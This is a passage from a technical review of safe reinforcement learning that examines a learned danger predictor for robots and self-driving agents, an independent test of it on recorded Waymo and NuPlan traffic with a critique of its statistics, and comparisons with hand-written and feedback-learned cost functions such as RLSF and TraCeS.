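An agent can trade safety for performance, so comparing two agents at one safety setting might only show that they made different trades. Mani and colleagues therefore varied the settings on the hand and ant tasks, changing the cost limit for CPO and the initial weight on the safety constraint for the agent with the safety critic. They then plotted each agent's total cost in training against its final return. At a given level of safety, the agents with the danger input generally performed better, and the advantage grew as the settings became stricter.

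Stricter settings always reduced the number of failures in these tests, but this is not true of every algorithm. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, PPO-Lagrangian did worse on both reward and safety with a cost limit of 2 than with a limit of 25. Lowering the limit may therefore reduce performance without improving safety.

The danger input helped the walking robots less evenly, improving safety or performance on each one but not always both. Mani and colleagues tested only CPO and CRPO on these robots and report the results as learning curves. On the ant, SR-CRPO performed about as well as CRPO with far fewer falls, while SR-CPO outperformed CPO but fell only slightly less often. On the hopper, SR-CRPO had the highest return and the fewest falls. On Walker2d, SR-CPO had the highest return, with about as many falls as SR-CRPO.

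### Using the predictor on a second task

If the steps-to-cost model learns something general about hazards, it should also help an agent with a different goal. Ray and colleagues expected learned safety rules to transfer in this way. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for another.

Mani and colleagues trained a steps-to-cost model in PointButton1 and transferred it to PointGoal1. The combined scan was useful because it gives the robot the same number of inputs in both tasks. A new policy learned faster with the transferred model, even when the model stayed frozen.

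A second experiment transferred the policy as well. CPO learned PointGoal1 faster when it started from its PointButton1 policy than from random weights. SR-CPO, which started with both its transferred policy and a frozen steps-to-cost model, learned faster still. When the steps-to-cost model was also trained further, the agent learned even faster and kept to its cost limit better.

The second experiment is harder to interpret because SR-CPO had more than twice the return of CPO in PointButton1, so its transferred policy may have been a better starting point regardless of the predictor. The experiment without policy transfer avoids this problem, so it is clearer evidence that the predictor itself is reusable.

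The frozen model also remained useful when the cost limit in PointGoal1 differed from the limit of 10 it was trained with. This is expected, because its labels do not depend on how much cost is acceptable. Sootla and colleagues' policies can also adapt to a new limit, because they take the budget as an input and the limit sets that budget at the start of an episode. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets.

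PointGoal1 was a fairly easy test of transfer from PointButton1, because its only penalised objects are hazard zones, which also appear in PointButton1. Transfer in the opposite direction would be harder, because a model trained in PointGoal1 would not have been trained on moving objects or wrong buttons and might output low danger estimates near them until the robot had run into a few.

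## Do the gains hold on recorded road traffic?

In December 2025, Keswani and Bhattacharyya published what still seems to be the only independent test of SRPL. They replaced the driving benchmark's artificial roads with scenes recorded in real traffic. The danger input lowered the cost and raised the success rate of most algorithms on one set of recordings. On the other set, it helped some algorithms and harmed others, leaving the average success rate unchanged.

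### From a recording to a driving task

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built NuPlan from 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). The recording cars had human drivers, who were told to drive naturally and safely. Keswani and Bhattacharyya use only the Boston scenes, which average 52 vehicles, 22 pedestrians and a route of 90 metres. Their Waymo scenes average 85 vehicles, 12 pedestrians and a route of 130 metres.

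Recorded traffic can't react to the agent. If the agent brakes where the human driver kept going, a recorded car behind it may hit it. A danger signal trained on such collisions would rate braking as dangerous. NuPlan's simulator can replace the recorded vehicles with simulated ones that follow their lane and adjust their speed, which Karnchanachari and colleagues say reduces false collisions. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths.

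Keswani and Bhattacharyya replay both datasets in MetaDrive and say that the background traffic reacts to the agent, but they don't describe the rules it follows. Their test therefore has more realistic road layouts and traffic density than the earlier benchmark, but the way other drivers respond may be no more realistic.

For each dataset, agents trained on 5,000 scenes and were tested on 1,000 others. The experiments used five on-policy algorithms, each with and without the danger input: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-PID, OnCRPO (a version of CRPO) and P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization). Every agent trained for 3.84 million steps, and each version was run with four random seeds.

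### Gains on Waymo, mixed results on NuPlan

Each cell in the table gives the result without the danger input, then the result with it. Cost is the average per scene, and success is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination. An asterisk marks a change that Keswani and Bhattacharyya report as statistically significant. The last row is the plain average of the five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | NuPlan: cost | NuPlan: success |
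|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52* | 0.88 → 0.82* | 3.26 → 1.33 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54* | 0.81 → 0.90* | 1.57 → 1.15* | 0.72 → 0.66* |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.67 → 0.92* | 2.49 → 5.17* | 0.52 → 0.71* |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60* | 0.82 → 0.83 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 0.92 → 0.74* |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25* | 0.89 → 0.93 | 3.24 → 2.75* | 0.78 → 0.85* |
| Average | 1.95 → 1.43 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 2.42 → 2.78 | 0.75 → 0.75 |

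On the Waymo scenes, the danger input cut the average cost by 27% and raised the average success rate by about 7 percentage points. PPO-Lagrangian, OnCRPO and P3O improved on both measures. The agents with the input also learned faster early in training.

On the NuPlan scenes, average success did not change and average cost rose by 15%. Only P3O improved on both measures. OnCRPO did worst, as its cost more than doubled and its success rate fell by 18 points. TRPO-PID reached its destination more often, but its cost doubled.

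All of these agents were still far less safe than the recorded human drivers. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed the human drives, the average cost was 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on NuPlan. The lowest cost of any SRPL agent was 1.22 on Waymo and 1.15 on NuPlan.

### Why did CPO become more cautious?

In the simulated benchmarks of Mani and colleagues, SR-CPO outperformed CPO on all four main tasks. On recorded traffic, the danger input lowered both CPO's cost and its success rate. On the NuPlan scenes, the cost fell by 59% and the success rate by one point, which would be an excellent trade-off if the result is real.

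Keswani and Bhattacharyya see both results as signs of excessive caution. They did not test their explanation that CPO's strict update limits interact badly with the danger predictions. Training SR-CPO with looser limits would be one way to test it.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. TRPO-PID also limits the size of each update, yet its success rate rose by 25 points on Waymo and 19 on NuPlan, so a limit on update size can't be the whole explanation. SR-CPO left the road in 21% of Waymo scenes, compared with 16% for plain CPO. A car that was merely timid should stay on the road at least as often as it did under plain CPO.

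CPO may also have had less to gain from an extra warning because it already drove well. Plain CPO succeeded in 88% of the Waymo scenes and on only 9% of its drives in the driving benchmark of Mani and colleagues, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. But a smaller potential gain wouldn't explain why the warning lowered CPO's success rate.

### Moving to the other dataset

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each agent on the dataset it had not trained on, without any further learning. This is called *zero-shot transfer*.

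| Algorithm | Waymo to NuPlan: cost | Waymo to NuPlan: success | NuPlan to Waymo: cost | NuPlan to Waymo: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.13 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 2.12 → 2.63 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.85 → 1.61 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 3.49 → 1.45 | 0.75 → 0.60 |
| TRPO-PID | 9.70 → 3.25 | 0.56 → 0.65 | 2.95 → 5.43 | 0.42 → 0.69 |
| OnCRPO | 2.50 → 4.56 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 7.61 → 3.81 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
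| P3O | 3.23 → 1.79 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 2.22 → 2.68 | 0.74 → 0.92 |

The paper concludes that the danger input improves generalisation in several cases. Of the ten comparisons, two improved on both cost and success, one got worse on both, and seven improved on one but got worse on the other. Which measure improved also varied. P3O gained 18 points of success when it moved from NuPlan to Waymo and lost 19 in the other direction.

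CPO had the best transfer result. On NuPlan, the SR-CPO agent trained on Waymo had a lower cost (0.86) than the one trained on NuPlan (1.33), and a higher success rate. Its caution reduced its success on Waymo but not on NuPlan.

Agents generally transferred better from Waymo to NuPlan than in the opposite direction. Averaged over all ten agents, success on NuPlan was about 7 points lower after training on Waymo than after training on NuPlan. In the opposite direction, the gap was about 13 points. Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute this to the greater diversity of the Waymo scenes, which have more vehicles, longer routes and more intersections. This explanation is plausible, but with only two datasets, any other difference between them could also explain the result.

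The paper recommends SR-PPO-Lagrangian where safety matters most, because the danger input lowered its cost in all four combinations of training and test data. But the input also lowered the success rate in three of the four. In both transfer tests, the average reward, which mostly depends on distance covered, fell by at least 31%, and a car that covers less distance has fewer chances to hit something.

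*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports an extreme case of this on a simulated race track, where none of the agents completed even one stage. Across six groups of agents, average cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.98, so a low cost mostly meant the car had barely moved. The cars in the NuPlan and Waymo tests did much better, but some of SR-PPO-Lagrangian's lower cost may also come from travelling less far.

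### Noisy sensors

The danger input looked most useful in a test with faulty distance readings. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the laser-like scan of agents trained on Waymo and tested them on 500 scenes at each noise level. Plain CPO's average cost rose from about 2 without noise to more than 10, even at fairly low noise levels, while SR-CPO's stayed below 3 at every level tested. The other algorithms with the danger input also had higher rewards and lower costs than their plain versions when the noise was low or moderate.

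To find out why, Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the actions that CPO and SR-CPO chose for 100 observations with and without noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 1% and then 10% of the sensor's 50-metre range, which means typical errors of half a metre and five metres. They report that SR-CPO's actions varied less than CPO's, with a reduction in variance of 3.5 percentage points for the weaker noise and 79.7 for the stronger. They believe that the danger prediction acts as a stabilising signal.

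This doesn't fully explain the result, because the steps-to-cost model reads the same scan as the policy, so noise should disturb its predictions too. The predictions might still be steadier than the scan if the network combines many readings and the errors partly cancel out. Alternatively, SR-CPO may have learned to vary its actions less in general, so that noise changes them less. Adding the same noise to only the policy's scan, and then to only the steps-to-cost model's scan, would help separate these explanations.

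The noise was also simpler than most real sensor faults. The test added random errors to the readings, whereas fog or rain can hide a whole group of objects at once. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they still need to test more realistic faults. The NuPlan recordings don't provide these, because Karnchanachari and colleagues left out heavy rain and night driving, which would have made their automatic labels less accurate.

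### An effect size that is too large

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report very large effect sizes. They give $r=0.85$ for the rise in PPO-Lagrangian's success rate on Waymo from 81% to 90%, and they count any value of 0.5 or more as large. However, the formula they state cannot produce 0.85 from 1,000 pairs of successes and failures.

They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. As Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, explains, statistical software by default leaves out pairs with no difference. When each outcome is either success or failure, all remaining differences have the same size. The test then only compares the number of scenes gained, $b$, with the number lost, $c$:

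$$
z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},\qquad r=\frac{|z|}{\sqrt{n}} .
$$

A gain of 9 points in 1,000 scenes means that the agent with the danger input gained 90 more scenes than it lost ($b-c=90$). The effect size $r$ is largest if it lost none, in which case $z=\sqrt{90}\approx 9.5$ and, with $n=1{,}000$, $r$ is 0.30. Averaging each outcome over four trained agents would raise this maximum to about 0.6, still well below 0.85.

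The reported value is possible if $n$ counts only the scenes whose outcome changed. The effect size is then $(b-c)/(b+c)$, which is 0.85 for 98 scenes gained and 8 lost. Some researchers calculate it this way, for instance in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026). But Keswani and Bhattacharyya define $n$ as the sample size and describe their sample as 1,000 pairs.

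Under the definition that counts only changed scenes, $r$ measures how one-sided the changes were and depends very little on their number. An agent that gained ten scenes and lost none would have an effect size of 1, even though its success rate rose by only one point. A value of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the danger input had a large effect on driving, and the 9-point gain is a better guide to the size of that effect.

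The effect sizes for cost have a similar problem. PPO-Lagrangian's cost reduction on Waymo has a reported $r$ of 0.78. For $r$ to be that large with $n=1{,}000$, the cost would have to differ in at least 608 scenes and be lower with the danger input in nearly all of them.

### Averages and ranks

The asterisks in the cost columns can also be misleading. On NuPlan, OnCRPO's average cost rose from 1.56 to 3.52 but has no asterisk, while CPO's smaller change on Waymo, from 2.00 to 1.52, has one. This can happen because the Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so one very long collision counts for little more than a moderately long one.

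A paired t-test compares the average costs. Given the printed standard deviations, OnCRPO's increase would be significant under this test whatever the correlation between the two agents' costs across scenes. So would CPO's large cost reduction on NuPlan, which also lacks an asterisk. PPO-Lagrangian's reduction on Waymo would be significant only if the correlation between its costs with and without the danger input were above roughly 0.46. If those costs were uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about −0.18 to 1.16, which includes zero.

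Urbano shows that the choice of test matters more as the sample grows. In simulations with skewed differences whose true average was zero, the Wilcoxon test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference in 63% of samples of 500 and in all samples of 5,000. The t-test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% at both sizes. Driving costs are heavily skewed, since most of the total can come from a few bad scenes, but the Wilcoxon test has this problem only if the differences between the two agents are also skewed. Success rates are not affected, because all nonzero differences have the same size.

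### Would new training runs give the same result?

A thousand test scenes can show fairly precisely whether one trained agent drives better than another, but even more scenes wouldn't show whether the danger input caused the difference. Two agents trained with the same method also differ, because random starting weights and early experience can lead one to a good policy and the other to a poor one.

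Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained four agents per version but don't explain how they combined the results. Most of the standard deviations they report for success match those of single yes-or-no outcomes. For example, a success rate of 0.81 would give $\sqrt{0.81\times0.19}\approx0.39$, which is the value they report. Averaging the four agents' outcomes in each scene would normally give a smaller spread, so the table may describe one agent per version or all four agents' drives pooled together. In either case, their tests pair scenes and leave out the variation between training runs.

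They cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) as a reason not to rely on average scores alone. But that paper's main concern is the small number of training runs in most studies, and it recommends reporting intervals that reflect the resulting uncertainty.

Tetteh and Fleming measured how much results can vary when training is repeated, using the same simulator and software library. They trained two sets of agents with effectively identical settings. The share of test drives that ended in catastrophe, meaning a cost of more than four times the limit, differed between the sets by 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, it differed by 11.5 points even between agents that used the same four random seeds. These differences are about as large as PPO-Lagrangian's 9-point gain, although they don't translate directly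 into success rates on Waymo because the roads and the measure were different.

Chance could also explain a pattern in the main results. Without the danger input, TRPO-PID had the lowest success rate on both datasets, and it gained the most when the input was added. OnCRPO had the highest success rate on NuPlan and lost the most. If an agent's score is unusually low or high partly by luck, a newly trained agent will tend to score closer to the average, whether or not it has a danger input. The same pattern would appear if the danger input really did help weak agents most.

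Four runs per version are just enough for a test that treats each trained agent as one observation to reach significance at the 5% level. Eight agents can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. If all four agents with the danger input outperformed all four without it, the two-sided probability of so complete a separation by chance would be 2 in 70, or about 3%. Any overlap between the groups would raise it above 5%.

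## How does a learned danger signal compare with a hand-written cost function?

A cost function defines harm, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to each collision. It may also signal danger before harm occurs, for example by assigning a cost to driving too close to the car in front. Together with the cost limit, it sets how much harm the designer tolerates.

A steps-to-cost model takes over only the warning, so the fair comparison is between the model and the warnings that people write by hand.

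### Distances and margins

The simplest hand-written warning is the distance to the nearest hazard, which Mani and colleagues supplied to their island agent. A *signed safety margin* subtracts a required clearance from this distance. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives the example

$$
\nu(s)=\min_i \lVert \text{pos}(s)-X_i\rVert-d_{\text{safe}},
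$$

where $\text{pos}(s)$ is the robot's position, $X_i$ is the position of obstacle $i$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the clearance. The robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes too close.

A hand-written cost for coming within a set distance of an obstacle counts closeness itself as harm. Suppose that distance is 0.5 metres and the robot has to use a doorway whose posts are 0.4 metres from its centre on either side. Each step in the doorway then adds a cost of 1, although the robot touches nothing, and ten such steps use up a cost limit of 10. A learned danger signal given to the robot as an input would not count towards that limit.

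*Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a graded penalty for a robot arm. The reward drops by $\beta/(d+\epsilon)$ for each sampled point on the arm's tool that is within a set margin of an obstacle, where $d$ is the point's distance from the obstacle. With $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ metres, the penalty is about 9 at ten centimetres and 50 at one centimetre. A second term rewards movements that point away from obstacles. The paper notes that neither term guarantees safety.

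| | Distance or margin written by hand | Steps-to-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | People identify and locate the hazards and choose the clearance | People write a rule that recognises failure, and the agent has to fail |
| Density of signal | An informative value at every step within range | An output at every step, informative only once the agent has failed in similar states |
| Typical errors | Ignores walls, speed and hazards that nobody listed | Reflects past behaviour, including lucky escapes |
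| Before the first failure | Works from the first step | Random at first, then "safe" everywhere |
| Inspection | People can read the formula | People have to test the predictions |

**Effort.** The formula for a margin is short, but its inputs can be hard to obtain. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms that act on camera images and written instructions. It argues that barrier functions, formulas for filtering out unsafe actions, need more precise geometry and camera calibration than such robots will have in practice. It instead trains a network to predict the probability of touching an obstacle at each step of a planned movement. The effort then goes into collecting collision data rather than measuring the scene. For each of four groups of tasks, the training data included 750 simulated trajectories with collisions and 750 without.

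SafeDojo's robot completed 53% of its tasks without a collision, compared with 29% for a robot with a hand-built barrier filter. The learned signal may not explain the whole gap, because SafeDojo also trained its policy further, whereas the filter only corrected a finished policy that scored 39% without it. SafeVLA is a closer comparison because it also trains the policy under a safety constraint but doesn't learn its safety signal. It reached 45%. When the researchers moved the obstacles to places not used in training, both SafeDojo and SafeVLA reached about 50%.

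Straight-line distance is misleading when a wall separates the agent from the hazard. An agent in a corridor may be one metre from a pit on the other side of the wall but fifteen metres from it on foot. Straight-line distance would mark the corridor as dangerous. A steps-to-cost model would learn that the corridor is safe, because no recorded trajectory passes through the wall. The designer could use walking distance instead, but that requires a map.

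Speed causes a similar problem. Suppose a car is 15 metres from a stationary lorry and the required clearance is 5 metres, so the margin is 10 metres at any speed. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 1.6 metres to stop from 18 kilometres per hour and 25 metres from 72. The margin is therefore the same whether the situation is harmless or braking can't prevent a crash. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that a safe value now does not imply that the agent can stay safe, because of its dynamics and the limits on its actions. A steps-to-cost model can learn the effect of speed from crashes if speed is part of the state.

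The learned signal has the opposite weakness because it labels a narrow escape as safe, while a distance measurement would still show how close the agent came to the hazard.

An untrained steps-to-cost model gives nearly arbitrary predictions, and early training can make them worse. If the agent's first twenty episodes happen to contain no failure, the network learns to predict safety everywhere, including at the edge of a cliff. A hand-written safety margin gives a useful warning there on the first visit.

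The two can also be combined. A designer could count each entry into the safety margin as a failure when labelling states for the steps-to-cost model. The model would then learn from near misses, which are more common and less harmful than crashes, but it would predict near misses rather than crashes.

An engineer can see from the formula that a hand-written margin ignores speed. To check a learned steps-to-cost model, the engineer could collect all states where it predicted a 30% chance of failure within ten steps and count how often failure followed. This would reveal a general bias but could miss errors in rare situations.

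No published experiment seems to have compared a steps-to-cost input directly with a dense hand-written cost. Mani and colleagues compare a hand-written distance with no danger signal in their island experiment, and a learned signal with none in their main experiments. Their navigation tasks come closest to a direct comparison, because plain CPO already receives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction. Adding the steps-to-cost input still improved its performance, so the prediction was useful even alongside the raw distances. But the policy had to learn which distances mattered, whereas a hand-written cost would have specified them.

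### A predictor inherits its cost function's mistakes

In the traffic experiments of Keswani and Bhattacharyya, the car incurs a cost only if it hits a vehicle or pedestrian or leaves the road. Suppose it cuts in front of other cars 200 times. The other driver brakes hard and avoids a crash 195 times, and the cars collide the other five times. The steps-to-cost model correctly learns that cutting in leads to a collision 2.5% of the time, but it contains no information about the 195 drivers who had to brake. If the simulated drivers always braked in time, the model would learn that cutting in is safe.

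If the cost function omits a harm, the agent can't discover the omission during training. The policy can learn from the actual costs to discount an exaggerated warning, but an omitted harm never appears in those costs, so the policy's experience matches the faulty prediction.

A cost function can also penalise harmless behaviour. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) describes a car that briefly leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. This may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed cost for time spent outside the lane would be wrong in one case. A steps-to-cost model trained on that cost would predict danger from a sensible manoeuvre.

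The learned danger signal doesn't record severity, even if the cost function does. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's labelling rule checks only whether the cost is above 0. If the designer assigned a cost of 100 to hitting a pedestrian and 1 to brushing a cone, the constrained algorithm would use the difference, but the steps-to-cost labels would be the same for both. SafeDojo's yes-or-no collision labels similarly don't record the force of a contact or how close the arm came to one.

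One remedy would be to train a separate steps-to-cost model for each kind of harm. The policy could then distinguish a likely scratch from a less likely but fatal crash. However, the model for fatal crashes would have few examples to learn from.

Another option is a graded cost, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) derives from a learned reachability value. The cost is 0 while the car can still avoid a violation, then rises continuously to a maximum of 1. It therefore distinguishes slight from severe violations until it reaches that maximum. The learned value supplies the warning, but it still depends on a hand-written margin that defines a collision.

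### Learning the cost from labelled segments

Some methods also learn the definition of harm. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) give aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes as examples of behaviour that is hard to capture in a formula. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an evaluator judges the agent's trajectories between rounds of training. The designer still supplies the reward and the cost limit.

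The evaluator watches a whole trajectory, which the method then divides into segments. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The difficulty is to work out which step that was. If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ is safe, the natural model for a segment is

$$
p(\text{segment safe})=\prod_t p(s_t,a_t).
$$

For long segments this product collapses. With $p=0.9$ at each of 500 steps, it is about $10^{-23}$, which makes training unstable. RLSF therefore gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. Truly unsafe steps always get the right label, while safe steps sometimes get the wrong one. The best classifier estimates

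$$
p^{*}(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},
$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the step appears in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half.

Suppose a harmless stretch of road that leads to a dangerous junction appears in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones. Its estimated probability of being safe is 0.375, so RLSF marks it as harmful. Chirra and colleagues prove that the inferred cost is never below the true cost, so a policy that meets the cost limit under the inferred cost also meets it under the true one. The proof assumes an exact classifier and feedback on every kind of step, so the guarantee is only approximate with a real network.

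The table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true costs. Circle robots have to stay inside a boundary, and HalfCheetah and Walker2d have a speed limit. Harm is the share of steps with a violation for these tasks and the total cost per episode for the others.

| Task | True cost known: return | True cost known: harm | RLSF: return | RLSF: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 | 0.4% | 36.4 | 1.9% |
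| HalfCheetah | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (limit 35) | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 |

Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF came within about 80% of the known-cost performance on 7 of 11 tasks. The comparison is strict because it sets the average of six RLSF runs against the best run with known costs. RLSF did worst on the Push tasks, where it earned about half the return.

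The cost function inferred from the simple point robot could also be reused to train a four-legged robot. In the Goal task, the four-legged robot had an average cost of 37 when trained with the inferred function and 41 when trained with the true one, though its return was slightly lower with the inferred function.

RLSF reduces the evaluator's work by showing only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states. In one test it made about 1,950 queries. But the Goal, Push and driving tasks needed a label for every step. In Goal and Push, the robot touches small obstacles too briefly for longer segments to be informative. In the driving tasks, the untrained car was so unsafe that every long segment would have been unsafe. Labelling 1,950 episodes of 1,000 steps each, step by step, would take almost two million judgements. In these experiments, a script that read the true cost function supplied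 the labels, so the results don't show how well RLSF would work with tired or inconsistent people.

### Assigning blame without a cost or a limit

TraCeS requires neither the cost function nor the cost limit. The evaluator only accepts or rejects a trajectory, or the part of it up to some checkpoint. Low and colleagues assume that a violation is permanent, so nothing the agent does later can make a rejected trajectory acceptable.

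A network reads the trajectory step by step and gives each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the trajectory is still acceptable, and each factor also defines a cost:

$$
P(\text{acceptable})=\prod_t p_t,\qquad \tilde c_t=-\ln p_t .
$$

This is the product used in survival analysis, with $1-p_t$ as the hazard. If four steps have the factors 1, 0.98, 0.2 and 1, the trajectory has about a 20% chance of being acceptable. The costs are 0, 0.02, 1.61 and 0, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total. The network learns these factors from the accept-or-reject labels alone. A step that is common in accepted trajectories gets a factor near 1 even when it occurs in a rejected one.

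The designer chooses the share $d$ of trajectories that should be acceptable, and the algorithm keeps the average total cost below $-\ln d$. For $d=0.9$, this limit is 0.105, which is stricter than requiring an average probability of 90%. If nine trajectories in ten are certainly acceptable and the tenth has a 1% chance of being acceptable, the average probability is just over 90%, but the average cost is 0.46. This exceeds the limit, so the policy would have to become more cautious.

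Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, and its average cost was below the limit on all of them. They compared it with RLSF on eight of those tasks. Each cell in the table gives the reward, then the cost.

| Task | Cost and limit known (PPO-Lagrangian) | Only the limit known (RLSF) | Neither known (TraCeS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8 | 17.4, 11.3 |
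| Ant | 3,313, 14.4 | 2,221, 5.8 | 2,885, 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008, 2.1 | 2,469, 0.5 | 2,373, 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,578, 20.4 | 1,611, 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3 | 2,211, 24.1 |

TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks and used fewer labelled trajectories on six. RLSF often stayed far below the limit, as expected from its tendency to overestimate costs.

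Both methods began with a network pretrained on recorded data. In a separate test on four tasks, TraCeS started from random weights. Its rewards fell by 2% to 18%, but its average costs stayed under the limit. This version is closer to learning without prior safety information, though it still uses the labels.

The labels still have to be frequent and fairly accurate. In most of the main experiments, the network received a label every 20 steps. With a single label at the end of each episode, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, reaching 51 on HalfCheetah. When 5% of the labels were wrong, Hopper's average cost rose from 18 to 34.

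In a small study, a human evaluator judged whether the HalfCheetah robot fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trajectories per run, the robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 test episodes with TraCeS and in 15 with RLSF. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

TraCeS also gives the policy its network's running summary of the trajectory, which serves as a safety representation. The summary describes the past, so it is more like SauteRL's remaining budget than a forecast. A steps-to-cost model could add the forecast. That model could use RLSF's costs of 0 and 1 directly as failure labels. The TraCeS costs are above 0 at every step, so a designer would first have to choose a threshold above which a step counts as a failure.

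### Comparisons and demonstrations

People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories is safer than to judge one by itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes the standard model for such comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory depends on the difference between the two total costs. Costs of 2 and 5 therefore give the same preference probability as costs of 102 and 105. Because comparisons alone can't show whether either trajectory is acceptable, the paper's method also collects a safe-or-unsafe label. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) also combines comparisons and labels, but to learn from a fixed dataset, and the benchmark's cost function again provides them instead of a person.

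*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that yes-or-no judgements can replace explicit rewards and costs without raising the leading term in the number of trajectories. However, the number of judgements required grows faster than the number of trajectories as the remaining error $\epsilon$ shrinks. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the leading term of the bound by 64 for trajectories and by 256 for judgements.

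*Inverse constraint learning* uses demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common version. The algorithm knows the reward and has trajectories from an expert who maximises it while obeying an unknown constraint. It trains its own policy on the reward, then looks for the constraint that best separates the states this policy visits from those the expert visits:

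$$
\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\; J(\hat\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c).
$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the total cost of a policy $\pi$ under the candidate constraint $c$, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi_E$ is the expert. The policy then has to obey the new constraint, and the process repeats. Suppose an expert driver who wants to arrive quickly always goes around a school playground. The learned policy will at first drive across it, and the algorithm will infer that the playground is off limits. This comparison provides no evidence about a dangerous place that is on neither the expert's route nor the learned policy's.

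The inference depends on knowing what the expert wants. If one driver avoids the motorway for fear of speed, an algorithm that assumes all drivers want to arrive quickly may infer that motorways are forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this by grouping the demonstrations, then learning separate preferences for each group and one set of constraints for all. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) drops the related assumption that people can judge safety separately from the task.

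In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train a policy to imitate experts who obey several constraints of different types. They report that the policy learned to comply with them.

Demonstrations can also help when a person has already written the constraint. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) requires a rule that checks whether a state is allowed, plus a modest number of imperfect but safe demonstrations. The agent learns a model of the dynamics, simulates each plan several times and discards it if too many simulations break the rule. The danger signal therefore combines a hand-written definition of harm with a learned prediction of movement. On a surgical robot, SAVED succeeded in over 75% of attempts during the first 50 training rounds, compared with less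 than 5% for the other algorithms.

| Method | What people supply | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Steps-to-cost model | A rule that recognises failures, and a cost limit | The warning |
| RLSF | Safe-or-unsafe labels for segments, and a cost limit | The cost of each step |
| TraCeS | Accept-or-reject labels, and the desired share of acceptable trajectories | The cost of each step |
| Preference-based inference | Comparisons between trajectories, and safe-or-unsafe labels | The cost of each step |
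| Inverse constraint learning | Expert trajectories, and usually the reward | Which states are off limits |
| SAVED | A rule that checks any state, and safe demonstrations | The dynamics from which it forecasts violations |

RLSF and the version of TraCeS with random starting weights are fairly close to learning without prior safety information. Their labels, like a collision cost, apply to the agent's own attempts and come after the event, but a person has to keep supplying them throughout training. Learning from demonstrations is further from that setting, because the agent receives information about safe behaviour before its first episode. The agent may then need few failures of its own, or none if it learns only from recordings.
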